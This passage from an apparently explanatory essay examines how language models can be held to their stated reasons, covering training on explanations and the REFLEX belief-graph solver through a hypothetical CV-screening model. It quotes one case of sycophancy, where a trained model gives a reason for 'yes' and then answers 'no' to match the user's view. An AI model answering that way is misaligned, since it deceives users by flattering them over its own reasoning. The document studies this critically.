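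The gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when the altered question was a new one on a related topic, which is closer to Mr Lind's case. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better explanations. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions, and it helped little with cues that argued *against* an option. The training usually reduced accuracy on the questions themselves by 1 or 2 points.

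One of their examples shows what this training does for answerability. A user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called it a minor matter and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that such disregard is typically judged unacceptable and that it would answer yes, but then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

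The trained reply is more faithful but no better as a defence. The model states a good reason for one answer and gives the other because the user prefers it. The training changes the explanation to fit the model's behaviour, but under the duty to accept consequences, the model must change its behaviour to fit its reasons or give those reasons up. The same training might lead the screening model to say, "I rejected Ms Okafor for lack of experience, but I would have overlooked this if she had gone to a famous university." This explanation would correctly predict the verdict on Lind. It would also usefully give the recruiter something to object to, but the training does nothing to ensure that the model responds well to the objection.

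### Keeping the record outside the model

A developer can leave the model unchanged and attach software that keeps track of its claims. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built an early system of this kind, called REFLEX. Its underlying language model answered that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with more confidence about the spiders. Like maieutic prompting, REFLEX prompted the model to explain why each answer might be true, support each explanation in turn and judge the resulting statements. It also prompted the model to judge whether each inference was acceptable. These steps produced a belief graph, a network of statements joined by links of implication and contradiction.

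Each statement in the graph is labeled true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Reversing a label or breaking a link adds a penalty equal to the confidence in that label or link. A solver then finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose the screening model accepts the three statements below, and is 0.98 confident that the first two together rule out the third. (REFLEX would also add the negation of each statement, which this example leaves out.)

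| Way to remove the conflict | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reject "The post requires two years' experience" | 0.90 |
| Reject "Mr Lind has one year of experience" | 0.95 |
| Reject "Mr Lind meets every requirement" | 0.60 |
| Keep all three and break the link between them | 0.98 |

The solver rejects the claim that Lind meets every requirement because the model is least confident in it. If his famous university had raised the model's confidence in that claim to 0.97, the solver would instead reject the two-year requirement, even if the advert plainly states it. The solver keeps the statements in which the model is most confident, and these are not always the best supported.

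Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of inferences with accepted premises where the system also accepted the conclusion. Across three sets of questions, REFLEX raised this from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The solver corrected some errors but introduced others. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the model's correct judgement that river deltas cannot always provide it. Kassner and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model that is now very old, and left newer ones to later work.

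This consistency score suits the duty to accept consequences better than precision does, because a system can improve it either by accepting a conclusion or by giving up a premise. But as with maieutic prompting, the program produces the consistency, so REFLEX can restore it without the model retracting anything. Anyone who asked the model directly about spiders would still get its original answer. A user who saw only the system's new verdict would not learn that the system had overruled an earlier claim. Kassner and colleagues point out that the graph can show why the system overruled a belief, so the software could report the change, but they didn't test this with users.

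A belief graph also records much more than a speaker's commitments. REFLEX's graphs contained over 350 statements and links per question on average, most of which the model had never asserted to a user. To hold a model to its reasons, the software would need a record closer to the commitment stores Prakken describes, listing what the model has told this user and what it has withdrawn. Two of the 2026 proposals described earlier do part of this. One runs a solver over a model's answers after each new question, and *Elenchus* keeps such a record for a person.

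The screening model's software could store the two-year premise with the line of the advert that supports it, and add both to the context when Lind's CV arrives. It could then require the model to apply, amend or withdraw the premise before giving a verdict, and to tell the recruiter which it did. Limpijankit and colleagues' results suggest that this reminder would help the model apply its premise, but Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make the model keep a bad one. The stored line would at least let the model check whether the premise was ever true.
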